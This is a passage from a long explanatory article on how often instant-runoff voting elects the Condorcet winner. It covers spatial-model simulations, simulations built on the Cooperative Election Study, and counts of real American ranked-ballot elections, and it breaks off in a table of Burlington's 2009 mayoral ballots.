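Impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture leave out ideology. Spatial models include it by giving every voter and candidate a position on one or more issues and having voters prefer the candidates closest to them. Exact calculation is hard with several issues and candidates, so researchers simulate thousands of elections. McCune and colleagues note that the approach is common enough that software packages for studying elections, such as VoteKit, include spatial ballot generators.

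IRV's Condorcet efficiency in these simulations ranges from 22 to 98 percent. Most of that variation comes from the number of candidates, the number of issues, and how widely the candidates are spread relative to the voters.

### How a simulation works

1. Choose the number of voters, candidates and issues. Each issue is one dimension of the policy space.
2. Draw each voter's position at random, usually from a normal (bell-curve) distribution, so that moderate positions are the most common.
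3. Draw the candidates' positions from the same distribution, or from a wider or narrower one.
4. Measure the straight-line distance from each voter to each candidate, and have each voter rank the candidates from nearest to farthest.
5. Count the ballots under each voting rule, and check whether IRV elects the Condorcet winner.
6. Repeat with new positions, often 10,000 times.

With a large normally distributed electorate, the Condorcet winner is the candidate nearest the center. If there are two issues, the line halfway between candidates A and B separates the voters who prefer A from those who prefer B. Any line through the center of a normal distribution has half the voters on each side, so if the center is on A's side of the halfway line, A has a majority. The candidate nearest the center therefore beats all the others, and there can be no cycle.

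Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, credits this result to Plott, who published it in 1967. Simulated electorates are finite samples, so they are never perfectly symmetrical, but cycles are still rare, and Darlington found them in fewer than 2.5 percent of 600,000 simulated elections. IRV's Condorcet efficiency in these models is therefore close to the share of elections in which it elects the most central candidate.

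### Candidates crowded near the center

Suppose voters' positions on a single issue are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One candidate stands at the center, and two rivals stand at equal distances on either side.

| Rivals' distance from center | Middle candidate's first preferences | Each rival's first preferences | Middle candidate against either rival |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
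| 0.5 | 19.7% | 40.1% | 59.9% |
| 1.0 | 38.3% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 2.0 | 68.3% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

The middle candidate is the Condorcet winner in every row, but IRV eliminates that candidate first when the rivals are at 0.5. This happens at any distance below 0.86, the point where each candidate has a third of first preferences. Moving all the candidates proportionally closer to the center doesn't change which one is nearest to it, so the Condorcet winner stays the same. But the outer candidates then take more first preferences near the center, where most voters are.

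Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, ran early simulations of this kind. Hayes (1987), in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, describes their design. Voters and candidates had positions on four issues. Chamberlin and Cohen drew each voter's position on the first issue from a normal distribution, then added random noise to each position to get the next. They placed candidates the same way, but with low, medium or high spread.

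Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* gives their Condorcet efficiencies for four candidates and 1,000 voters:

| Voter model | Plurality | IRV | Borda | Coombs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Impartial culture | 69% | 92% | 89% | 91% |
| Spatial, low candidate spread | 27% | 32% | 85% | 81% |
| Spatial, medium candidate spread | 33% | 60% | 86% | 99% |
| Spatial, high candidate spread | 70% | 84% | 97% | 99% |

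Hayes also reports the corresponding figures for plurality and Borda. Picking one of the four candidates at random would elect the Condorcet winner 25 percent of the time, so IRV does little better than chance at low spread. The Borda count and the Coombs rule do far better on the same ballots because they use lower rankings that IRV never counts.

IRV's efficiency also depended on the number of voters. At low spread, it was 72 percent with 21 voters and 32 percent with 1,000. A likely reason is that pairwise contests between crowded candidates are close, so in a small electorate chance often makes a less central candidate the Condorcet winner. That candidate is less likely to be squeezed. For example, if one candidate is at the center and a rival is 0.1 away on a single issue, the central candidate's expected lead is about 4 percentage points. Random variation in that lead is typically about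 22 points with 21 voters and 3 points with 1,000.

### Merrill's simulations

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, varied more of the settings, including the correlation between issues. He measured candidate spread by relative dispersion, the standard deviation of candidates' positions divided by that of voters' positions. At 0.5, candidates are half as spread out as voters.

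Accurate Democracy reprints results for five candidates from Merrill's 1988 book. Hayes gives the number of voters as 201.

| Relative dispersion | Issues | Correlation between issues | Plurality | Top-two runoff | IRV | Coombs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 80% | 78% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 67% | 87% | 86% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 61% | 79% | 83% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 81% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
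| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 21% | 31% | 34% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 28% | 44% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 27% | 39% | 38% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 42% | 62% | 72% | 94% |

Halving the candidates' spread lowers IRV's efficiency by 25 to 45 percentage points, depending on the other settings, but lowers the Coombs rule's by at most 7. In his abstract, Merrill describes IRV's results as "mixed, but generally intermediate" among the seven rules he tested, which fits IRV's position between plurality and Coombs.

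Merrill agrees with Chamberlin and Cohen that crowding hurts IRV, but their results differ on how badly IRV does at a given spread. According to Hayes, the candidates in Chamberlin and Cohen's medium setting had a variance of 1.0, the same as the voters. IRV's efficiency in that setting was 60 percent with four candidates. Merrill found 78 to 97 percent at equal spread with five candidates, even though a fifth candidate should lower efficiency.

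Correlation between issues probably explains some of the gap. In Chamberlin and Cohen's electorate, the correlations among the last three issues were 0.68 to 0.83, so the four issues behaved more like one or two. But correlation doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because an efficiency of 60 percent with four candidates would be low even with a single issue, which is the extreme case of correlation. In Darlington's single-issue simulations, IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 15 percent of elections with three candidates and 41 percent with five.

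The two studies may have defined spread differently. Accounts of Chamberlin and Cohen's low setting also conflict: Hayes gives it as 0.04 and Accurate Democracy as 0.4. The studies' figures are therefore better evidence that efficiency rises with spread than of how high it is at any particular spread.

### More issues, more candidates

Darlington simulated 10,000 elections for each combination of 3, 5, 10 or 15 candidates and one, two or three issues. Varying the number of voters from 15 to 501 made little difference. With 501 voters, IRV and the pairwise count chose different winners in 213 to 7,769 of the 10,000 elections, depending on the combination.

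The table below gives his results as failure rates. The last column gives Merrill's figures for impartial culture with 25 voters, as reprinted in Vandercruyssen's *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections* (1999). Darlington's rates are out of all elections, while Merrill's are out of only those with a Condorcet winner. This makes little difference because nearly all of Darlington's elections have one.

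| Candidates | One issue | Two issues | Three issues | Impartial culture |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 15.1% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 16.2% | 6.9% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 48.0% | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| 15 | 77.7% | 67.8% | 43.0% | – |

Darlington's results fit well with Merrill's. With five candidates, two uncorrelated issues and equal spread, Merrill's failure rate was 17 percent, close to Darlington's 16.2 percent. With four issues, Merrill's rate was 3 percent, which continues the decline from 16.2 to 6.9 percent in Darlington's results.

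Extra issues help IRV elect the Condorcet winner because they make it harder to surround a candidate. With one issue, two rivals can confine a candidate's first preferences to the voters between them. With two issues, surrounding a candidate takes at least three rivals, and with three issues it takes at least four.

Extending the earlier example to two issues shows the size of the effect. One candidate is at the center and two rivals are each 0.5 away, but each rival now differs from the center on a different issue, so their directions from the center form a right angle instead of being opposite.

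| Position of the two rivals | Central candidate's first preferences | Each rival's first preferences |
|---|---:|---:|
| On opposite sides | 19.7% | 40.1% |
| At right angles | 35.8% | 32.1% |

The central candidate still beats each rival by 59.9 to 40.1 percent, but now has the most first preferences instead of the fewest, and so wins under IRV. Because the rivals are at a right angle, the central candidate keeps all the voters on the side away from both of them. A squeeze is still possible, but only if the rivals are within 0.39 of the center, compared with 0.86 when they are on opposite sides.

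Correlation between issues lowers IRV's efficiency. If voters' views on taxes largely predict their views on policing, the two issues are closer to a single left-right line. In Merrill's simulations with four issues and a relative dispersion of 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 reduced IRV's efficiency from 72 to 50 percent.

IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner more often when there are more candidates, for two reasons. The most central candidate is more likely to have close rivals on every side, and has to survive more eliminations. Only the second reason applies under impartial culture, because candidates have no positions in that model. Its failure rate rises from 3.8 percent with three candidates to 22.1 percent with ten. When candidates have positions on two issues, the rate rises from 4.1 to 48 percent over the same range.

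Calia and Sivek (2023), in *Disagreement of Counting Methods in Simulated Ranked Preference Elections*, found the same pattern with truncated ballots. Their voters left off any candidate more than twice as far away as their favorite. With 10,000 voters, IRV's failure rate was:

| Candidates | Two issues | Three issues |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 16.2% | 8.6% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated elections.

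### Can these rates be applied to real elections?

Darlington's lowest failure rate, one in about 47 elections, is for three candidates whose positions on three issues are random. He argues that even this rate is a strong reason to avoid IRV. But real candidates do not choose their positions at random, and the simulation does not show that real elections resemble this case more than any other in the table, or that they fall within the table's range.

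The uncertainty in these failure rates comes from the assumptions, so simulating more elections would not help. With 10,000 elections for each combination, random error is at most about one percentage point, while the highest rate in the table is 36 times the lowest. To predict the failure rate in a particular city or country, a researcher would need to know how many serious candidates usually run there, which issues divide voters, and where the candidates stand.

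The simulations are more useful for finding out which conditions affect how often IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner, and in which direction. They give good reason to expect more failures when many candidates compete close to the center on one issue, and fewer when a few candidates differ on several issues. They also show that IRV's high efficiency under impartial culture doesn't hold for every plausible electorate.

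Real candidates also differ in qualities that nearly all voters value, such as honesty and experience. Darlington left these differences out because they make cycles less common, and he wanted to study how voting rules handle cycles. Omitting them probably also makes IRV look worse, because a candidate with wide appeal would attract first preferences from every part of the policy space.

He cites a 2012 study by Tideman and Plassmann as evidence that position matters. The study found that spatial models fit data from hundreds of real elections far better than models in which candidates differ only in quality. This supports using a spatial model, but not any particular spread or number of issues.

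### Voters who don't simply rank by distance

The basic simulation assumes voters know exactly where every candidate stands. Merrill also simulated voters who are uncertain about candidates' positions. According to Accurate Democracy, he found that IRV's efficiency rises with uncertainty but stays below that of a Condorcet method.

Voters' uncertainty about where candidates stand can help IRV elect the Condorcet winner, because a squeeze depends on voters sorting themselves precisely between neighboring candidates. If voters misjudge positions, some of those nearest an outer candidate will rank the central one first, and some of those nearest the central candidate will rank an outer one first. The central candidate gains more voters than it loses because it has few nearby voters to begin with. If uncertainty were so great that distance no longer mattered, rankings would be random, as under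 impartial culture. With five candidates, IRV's efficiency would then be about 89 percent, far above the 34 to 72 percent that Merrill found for crowded candidates.

By the same reasoning, uncertainty shouldn't always raise IRV's efficiency. With four uncorrelated issues and equal spread, efficiency was already 97 percent, so enough uncertainty would lower it. The definition of the Condorcet winner also matters, because uncertainty changes the ballots, and the candidate who wins every pairwise contest on them may not be the one voters would prefer if they were better informed.

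In his 1985 work, quoted in Electowiki's *Center squeeze*, Merrill described a "squeeze effect" that lowers Condorcet efficiency when candidates are crowded together (low relative dispersion). He found it especially strong under plurality, runoffs and IRV, because candidates need first-place votes to win under those rules. According to Accurate Democracy, IRV's efficiency also falls in a polarized society, as it does in the polarized electorates that Tomlinson and colleagues studied.

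Some political scientists think that voters judge candidates by direction as well as distance, and so may prefer a candidate who takes a stronger stand on their side of an issue to a nearer, more moderate one. Calia and Sivek simulated voters who weighed distance and direction about equally, with a small random term added. Across 5,000 elections with varying numbers of voters and candidates, IRV elected the Condorcet winner 85 percent of the time.

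In a second version, with five candidates and 500 voters, the figure was 76 percent. This version also had more truncated ballots, a different balance between distance and direction, and a different random term, so the lower figure can't be attributed to any one change. About 12 percent of its elections had no Condorcet winner, compared with 0.3 percent in the first version.

### How far from the center IRV's winners are

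A failure matters less if the winner is almost as central as the Condorcet winner. Accurate Democracy reports how often each rule elected the nearest, second-nearest, third-nearest and farthest candidate from the center in Chamberlin and Cohen's simulations with low spread:

| Rule | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Condorcet | 87% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| IRV | 33% | 33% | 29% | 5% |
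| Plurality | 23% | 27% | 12% | 38% |

IRV elected each of the three most central candidates about equally often and seldom elected the one farthest from the center, whom plurality elected most often. The Condorcet winner was not always the candidate nearest the center because the table measures distance from the center of the theoretical electorate, and a sample of 1,000 voters has a slightly different center.

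These ranks don't measure absolute distance. Failures are most common at low spread, where the candidates also differ least. All four are close to the center compared with most voters, so electing the third-nearest may make little difference to voters.

Calia and Sivek measured winners' distance from the center in 1,100 simulated five-candidate elections, using their model that combines distance and direction. On average, IRV winners were 8 percent farther from the center than Condorcet winners, and plurality winners were 33 percent farther. These averages include the many elections in which the rules agreed, so the gaps are larger in the elections where they disagreed.

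Darlington looked only at simulated elections in which the Condorcet winner lost under instant runoff voting. Across his 60 combinations of candidates, voters and issues, the Condorcet winner was closer to the center than the instant runoff winner in 81 to 98 percent of these elections. He concludes that the Condorcet winner should clearly win in such cases. But this result follows largely from the simulation's design, because when a symmetrical electorate ranks candidates by distance, the one nearest the center is the Condorcet winner, apart from sampling error. The result therefore isn't independent evidence that Condorcet winners are more central in real electorates, which may be lopsided.

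### Candidates who respond to the voting rule

All these simulations place candidates at random, regardless of the voting rule. Real candidates want to win, and the results suggest that the best position depends on the rule and on where the others stand. Hayes explains that Merrill's results give widely spread candidates a reason to move toward the center, where they are more likely to win, and give candidates who are crowded together a reason to move outward, because the outer ones do better.

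Central and outer positions should be equally attractive at some spread between the two. Merrill concluded that under plurality, runoffs and IRV, candidates who want to win would not all converge on the median voter. If so, the crowded fields in which IRV does worst may not last, because their candidates would gain by moving apart. Hayes notes that the advantage of a central position depends much less on spread under the Borda count, so candidates would have less reason to move away from the center.

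## Simulations built from surveys of American voters

Merrill, Darlington and others invented the electorates in their simulations, usually by drawing voters from a bell curve. Two teams have since taken voters' positions from the Cooperative Election Study (CES), an academic survey that asks more than 50,000 Americans about their political views. They still chose the candidates' positions at random.

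### From party identification to a line of voters

The first team was Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*. McCune and colleagues describe their method:

1. Divide a line from −0.5 on the left to 0.5 on the right into five equal segments.
2. Assign strong Democrats to the leftmost segment, and weaker Democrats and people who lean Democratic to the next. Do the same for Republicans on the right, and put people who lean to neither party in the middle.
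3. For each state, create 100,000 voters. Each segment's share of the survey sets the chance that a voter falls in it, and the exact position within the segment is random.
4. Pick four of these voters at random to be the candidates, matching the four who advance to Alaska's general election.
5. Have every voter rank all four candidates by distance, then record where the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner stand.
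6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 100,000 times for each state.

Foley's summary of a draft on Election Law Blog gives 250,000 elections per state. Either number is large enough to make random error negligible.

Foley writes that the Condorcet winner tended to be closer to the median voter than the IRV winner was in all states. This follows from the model, since by the median voter theorem the Condorcet winner is the candidate nearest the median voter. The IRV winner can be as close but never closer, so the result is informative only about the size of the gap.

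The gap was much larger in states where voters cluster around two separate peaks, such as Arizona. Most states have two peaks when voters' positions are based on party identification. The exceptions tend to be firmly Democratic or Republican states such as Massachusetts and North Dakota.

McCune and colleagues reran the simulations with slightly different electorates and got percentages they call largely in line with the originals. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the IRV winner was on average 0.142 from the median voter, 41 percent farther than the Condorcet winner, who was on average 0.101 away. The difference is about 4 percent of the length of the line.

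### Why polarization widens the gap

Polarization has two opposite effects on a moderate candidate's chances. Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, separate these effects with a model of three candidates: one at the median, a random left-leaning voter and a random right-leaning voter. More extreme voters are more likely to rank a partisan candidate first, which hurts the moderate. But the partisan candidates are drawn from those same voters, so they are more extreme too, and a wider range of voters' positions is closest to the moderate.

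Which effect is stronger depends on which voters move. If voters start out evenly spread from −1 to 1, the moderate on each side can expect a quarter of the first preferences. Atkinson and Ganz describe two changes, which the table applies to one side of the electorate.

| Change on one side | Moderate's expected share of that side |
|---|---:|
| None | 25.0% |
| Half the voters between 0 and 0.5 move to between 0.5 and 1 | 15.6% |
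| Half the voters between 0.5 and 0.75 move to between 0.75 and 1 | 26.6% |

The moderate candidate does worse when there are fewer voters in the center, and slightly better when partisans become more extreme. Atkinson and Ganz think the United States looks more like the first case. They cite Pew surveys in which the share of Republicans more conservative than the median Democrat rose from 64 percent in 1994 to 95 percent by 2017.

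### Ideology in place of party

Strong party identification is an imperfect sign of extreme views. McCune and colleagues point out that someone on the far left may feel little attachment to the Democratic Party, and someone who identifies with neither party may be a right-wing libertarian. They therefore used a CES question asking people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Each category covers one seventh of the line, or about 0.14.

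In most states this produces three clusters (liberal, middle of the road and conservative), because few people call themselves "somewhat" liberal or conservative. McCune and colleagues call these electorates trimodal. They also built a more polarized, bimodal version by moving middle-of-the-road voters who favor a party toward that party's side.

Each simulated electorate had 100,001 voters, and three or four of them became the candidates. The team left out elections with more candidates because they knew of no real single-winner IRV election with five or more viable ones. For every combination of state, electorate and number of candidates, they ran 100,000 elections under each of six models of voter behavior. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (IMD) published the work as part of a larger project that also covers real elections.

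The next table describes the models and gives average distances from the median voter across all states, for four candidates and bimodal electorates.

| Model | Voter behavior | Condorcet winner | IRV winner | IRV winner farther by |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Theoretical Ideal | Everyone votes, ranks all candidates and knows where they stand | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Ideological Truncation | Voters don't rank candidates more than 0.26 away | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
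| Random Truncation | A random 34% rank one candidate and 20% rank two | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| Abstention | Voters with no candidate within 0.14 stay home | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
| Noise | Each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14 | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
| Most Realistic | Ideological truncation, abstention and noise together | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

Ideological truncation nearly closes the gap by moving the Condorcet winner outward, from 0.101 to 0.144, while the IRV winner barely moves.

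Noise has almost no effect on either winner, even though it changes about 55 percent of ballots in four-candidate elections. Each voter's errors are independent, so in a large electorate they mostly cancel out.

Abstention moves both the instant runoff winner and the Condorcet winner away from the center, probably because few voters, and therefore few candidates, are near the center of a bimodal electorate. Voters there often have no candidate within 0.14 and stay home.

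The results also depend on the number of candidates and the shape of the electorate. The following percentages show how much farther the average IRV winner was from the median voter than the average Condorcet winner was.

| Electorate | Candidates | Theoretical Ideal | Ideological Truncation | Random Truncation | Abstention | Most Realistic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bimodal | 3 | 16% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 10% |
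| Bimodal | 4 | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% | 6% |
| Trimodal | 3 | 11% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Trimodal | 4 | 30% | 6% | 17% | 14% | 8% |

McCune and colleagues say truncation is the main reason the two rules converge. Their averages support this for four candidates. With three candidates, the gap between the rules is smaller to begin with, and ideological truncation removes less of it. In three-candidate trimodal elections, abstention narrows the gap more than either kind of truncation.

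### Differences between states

The averages combine states with very different results. The table gives distances from the median voter for the five states that McCune and colleagues examined most closely, again with four candidates and bimodal electorates. Each cell lists the Condorcet winner's distance, then the IRV winner's.

| State | Theoretical Ideal | IRV farther by | Ideological Truncation | IRV farther by | Most Realistic | IRV farther by |
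|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alaska | 0.097, 0.132 | 36% | 0.128, 0.139 | 9% | 0.132, 0.163 | 23% |
| California | 0.088, 0.124 | 41% | 0.122, 0.128 | 5% | 0.140, 0.144 | 3% |
| Michigan | 0.134, 0.189 | 41% | 0.201, 0.201 | 0% | 0.239, 0.258 | 8% |
| South Carolina | 0.105, 0.155 | 48% | 0.152, 0.157 | 3% | 0.195, 0.207 | 6% |
| Vermont | 0.059, 0.067 | 14% | 0.069, 0.070 | 1% | 0.077, 0.077 | 0% |

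Truncation eliminates Michigan's gap. McCune and colleagues give that gap as 41 percent in one place and 32.2 percent in another, but only 41 percent matches the distances in their table. Going from the ideal model to the most realistic one therefore reduces the gap by 81 percent, not the 75.5 percent they report.

In the ideal model, the gap is largest in states whose voters are widely spread and evenly balanced between left and right. Vermont's voters are less spread out and lean left. Alaska is unusual in keeping about two thirds of its original gap under the most realistic model. McCune and colleagues found no clear explanation for many of the differences between states.

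### How truncation moves the Condorcet winner outward

A squeezed centrist is the Condorcet winner only because voters on both wings rank the centrist as a second or later choice. The centrist loses that support when those voters leave the centrist off their ballots.

An invented example with McCune and colleagues' three-candidate cutoff shows the effect. The electorate is the polarized one described earlier, with 40 percent of voters in each outer quarter of the line and 20 percent in the middle half. The median voter is at 0, and the candidates are at −0.35, 0 and 0.30. Voters rank their favorite and any other candidate within 0.37 of their own position.

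| Pairwise contest | Complete ballots | Truncated ballots | Ranking neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle against left | 57.0–43.0 | 36.2–43.0 | 20.8 |
| Middle against right | 56.0–44.0 | 35.2–44.0 | 20.8 |
| Right against left | 51.0–49.0 | 51.0–49.0 | 0 |

The middle candidate is the Condorcet winner when ballots are complete, but when ballots are truncated, the middle candidate loses to both rivals and the right candidate becomes the Condorcet winner. The voters farthest from the center cause this change. For example, a voter at −0.45 prefers the middle candidate to the right candidate but ranks only the left candidate, so this voter's ballot doesn't count in the contest between the middle and right candidates.

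IRV elects the candidate on the right in both cases. First preferences are 43 percent for the left candidate, 13 percent for the middle and 44 percent for the right, so the middle candidate is eliminated first and the candidate on the right wins the final round by 51 to 49. Truncation turns a Condorcet failure into an election where IRV and a Condorcet method agree, without changing any voter's opinion or the IRV winner.

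Random truncation has a similar effect. If 35 percent of each candidate's supporters rank nobody else, the middle candidate loses to the right candidate by about 41 to 44 and to the left candidate by about 42 to 43. Truncation hurts the middle candidate most because that candidate has the fewest first preferences and so relies most on lower rankings.

IRV and Condorcet methods therefore converge in the simulations mostly because Condorcet methods do worse. This gives little reason to think that IRV chooses more central winners when voters truncate their ballots. McCune and colleagues cite Parsons and Hutchinson's argument that a Condorcet method may miss the "true" Condorcet winner when real voters depart from ideal behavior, as in the example above.

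Other rules can elect more central candidates than a Condorcet method does. Under the Bucklin rule, officials count first preferences, then add second preferences, and so on until a candidate appears on a majority of ballots. If several reach a majority in the same round, the one on the most ballots wins. In the most realistic model with four candidates and bimodal electorates, Bucklin winners were closest to the median voter on average in 29 states, Borda winners in 21, and IRV winners in Vermont, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Condorcet methods did not produce the closest winners in any state.

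### How much depends on the cutoffs

McCune and colleagues chose their truncation cutoffs so that about 35 percent of simulated voters would rank only one candidate, close to the median rate in competitive American elections. The gap also depends on which voters cast these bullet votes, which the 35 percent target doesn't determine. With four candidates and bimodal electorates, ideological truncation leaves a gap of 3 percent and random truncation leaves 18 percent, even though both produce roughly the same number of bullet votes. McCune and colleagues say they don't know which model is more realistic.

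They also doubt that distance alone decides where a voter stops ranking. Under their model, a voter at −0.5 facing candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would rank only the one at −0.4. But that voter might dislike the candidate at 0.4 enough to rank all three and make sure that candidate comes last.

The cutoff also falls from 0.37 with three candidates to 0.26 with four. An extra candidate usually puts someone else within a voter's range, so the range must be shorter to keep the same rate of bullet votes. A voter at −0.3 will therefore rank a candidate at 0 in a three-candidate race but not in a four-candidate one, unless that candidate is the voter's favorite. Real voters may not behave this way. The shorter range probably explains part of truncation's larger effect with four candidates, because more voters on both wings leave a centrist unranked.

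The abstention cutoff produces turnout of 60 to 70 percent in most three-candidate elections, similar to turnout in the 2024 presidential election. McCune and colleagues acknowledge that no data support their noise setting, but the results suggest that noise of this size has little effect.

Voters might also rank more candidates if a Condorcet method made those rankings count for more, which would make the ideal model more realistic. McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect this, since many voters already leave candidates unranked under IRV, though they gain nothing from it. They think bullet voting could even increase, because candidates to the left and right of a popular centrist would have a reason to ask their supporters not to rank the centrist. No public election has tested either prediction.

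These caveats make any precise estimate of the gap in real elections less reliable. The direction of the effect is more certain, at least with four candidates. In those simulations, both kinds of truncation moved the average Condorcet winner outward in all five states and in both types of electorate.

### How often the winners coincide

Both studies mainly measure the winner's distance from the median voter, not how often IRV elects the Condorcet winner. Two rules can have the same average distance even if one elects a candidate to the left of the median and the other elects a candidate to the right.

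In one example from McCune and colleagues, which simulated Michigan elections with four candidates, a trimodal electorate and the most realistic model, the average IRV winner was 0.116 from the median voter, slightly closer than the average Condorcet winner at 0.122. Yet the two rules chose different winners in about 35 percent of elections. IRV more often elected somewhat liberal or middle-of-the-road candidates, while the Condorcet method more often elected somewhat conservative ones.

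More than 99 percent of all the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner, so nearly all of these disagreements should be Condorcet failures. IRV's Condorcet efficiency in this setting would then be about 65 percent, even with truncated ballots. McCune and colleagues report no other agreement rate, so their results don't show whether realistic behavior makes the two rules agree more often.

Their distances do set a lower limit on how often the two winners differed in the ideal model. In Michigan's bimodal electorate, the IRV winner was on average 0.055 farther from the median voter than the Condorcet winner. Nobody in that electorate is more than 0.51 from the median, so the winners must have differed in at least a tenth of the elections. The true rate was probably much higher, because the minimum assumes that whenever the winners differed, the Condorcet winner stood at the median and the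 IRV winner stood at the far end of the line.

The available rate for the original study comes from a critic, Hill (2025). *Shaky political “science” misses mark on ranked choice voting* quotes Atkinson, Foley and Ganz as finding that IRV elected the Condorcet winner in only 60 percent of elections. Hill, who co-founded the pro-IRV group FairVote, contrasts this with 99 percent in real elections and dismisses the simulations as divorced from reality. He doesn't say which states or electorates the 60 percent covers.

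The figure is plausible for a model of this kind. Darlington's single-issue simulations, which placed voters on a bell curve, had failure rates of 15 percent with three candidates and 41 percent with five. A rate of 40 percent with four candidates would be high for a bell curve, but polarized electorates make a center squeeze more likely.

In *A Methodological Audit of Hill & Haughey's "Shaky Political Science Misses Mark"*, Undercurrent Events defends the study against much of Hill's criticism but accepts that the difference between 60 and 99 percent is a legitimate concern. It also notes that Atkinson and colleagues found IRV better than plurality at electing candidates near the center. McCune and colleagues' ideal model gave a similar result. With four candidates and bimodal electorates, plurality winners were on average 0.197 from the median voter, and IRV winners were 0.142 away.

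## What ranked ballots from American elections show

Some American election offices publish the rankings on every ballot. Researchers can use these records to work out who would have won each pairwise contest and check whether IRV elected the Condorcet winner, without assuming anything about the positions of voters or candidates. They have documented two Condorcet failures, in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009 and in Alaska in August 2022.

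### Two failures in 181 elections

Graham-Squire and McCune's database contains 182 elections from 2004 to 2022, none with a first-round majority. Of these, 181 had a Condorcet winner. IRV elected that candidate in 179 and failed in two, a failure rate of 1.1 percent.

Two failures in 181 elections are too few to give a precise rate. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.1 to 3.9 percent. If the true rate were 3.9 percent, 181 elections would have two or fewer failures only about one time in 40.

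The interval excludes some theoretical rates, including the 7.9 percent rate under impartial anonymous culture (IAC) for three-candidate elections without a first-round majority, which would mean about 14 failures in 181 elections. The 3.7 percent rate under impartial culture (IC) would mean six or seven, which is just inside the interval.

The interval allows for chance but assumes that the elections are independent and equally prone to failure. In fact, two thirds of them come from four cities: New York (41), San Francisco (32), Minneapolis (26) and Oakland (21). New York's were party primaries, in which a squeeze between left-wing and right-wing parties can't happen. A state that wants IRV for general elections might learn more from Alaska and Maine, which had one failure in 24 elections. But the interval for that rate runs from 0.1 to 21 percent, and picking out a group that contains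 a known failure can easily exaggerate the rate.

Graham-Squire and McCune didn't count the elections with a first-round majority, but they estimate there were at least 100. Including those would lower the failure rate to 0.7 percent or less.

### Other counts of the same elections

McCune and McCune (2022) had already analyzed 147 of the 182 elections. They found one failure, Burlington, among the 146 that had a Condorcet winner, a rate of 0.7 percent. The 35 elections added later included a second failure, Alaska's, which raised the rate to 1.1 percent.

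*The Frequency of Cycles and Condorcet Inconsistency with IRV* (Song, 2021) analyzes FairVote data on 172 elections from 2004 to 2020, each with three to 35 candidates. Every election had a Condorcet winner, and IRV elected that candidate in all but one, in Burlington, for a failure rate of 0.6 percent.

Song also estimated how often IRV fails by a method that draws on the elections in which it succeeded. The method takes the three strongest candidates and divides the first preferences of the Condorcet winner's weaker rival by those of the Condorcet winner. If the ratio is above 1, the Condorcet winner is last of the three and IRV will eliminate that candidate. Song fitted a smooth curve to the ratios, leaving out a few elections with very weak third candidates, and estimated a 2.1 percent chance of a ratio above 1. This uses much more of the data than a count of failures does. But the estimate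 depends on the curve's upper tail, where there was only one case, so another reasonable curve could give a noticeably different figure.

FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, examined 138 elections in four California cities in *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area So Far Have Produced Condorcet* and found that every one elected the Condorcet winner. FairVote has an interest in this result, but the calculation is simple and other researchers have checked many of the same ballots. The larger problem is that 92 of the 138 winners had a first-round majority, which guarantees that they were Condorcet winners. The other 46 elections had no failures, but that is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 7.7 percent among elections without a first-round majority.

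The largest published count, by Todd and Volić, covers 538 elections from FairVote's public data repository. Of these, 510 were for public office between 2004 and 2024, and 28 were for officers of the American Psychological Association. All but two had a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić discuss Burlington and Alaska, where instant runoff voting failed to elect the Condorcet winner, but they don't say whether it failed in any other elections. If it didn't, the failure rate is 2 out of the 536 elections with a Condorcet winner, or 0.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 1.3 percent.

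This rate is about a third of Graham-Squire and McCune's because the same two failures are divided by three times as many elections. Todd and Volić don't mention excluding elections with a first-round majority, and such elections are common. If only a third of the 536 had gone past the first round, as in the Bay Area, the rate among those would be 2 out of 179, or 1.1 percent again. The lower rate is therefore not evidence that IRV has improved or that the smaller database had unusually many failures by chance.

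These counts are not independent of one another because they include some of the same elections. Burlington is the only failure in the two earlier national counts, and Burlington and Alaska are the only failures named in the two later counts. Pooling them would count the same elections several times and make the interval misleadingly narrow.

### Burlington, 2009

Five candidates ran for mayor of Burlington in March 2009. The three strongest were the incumbent, Bob Kiss of the Progressive Party; Andy Montroll, a Democrat; and Kurt Wright, a Republican. The table shows the ballots with the other two candidates removed.

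| First choice | Next choice Kiss | Next choice Montroll | Next choice Wright | No next choice | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

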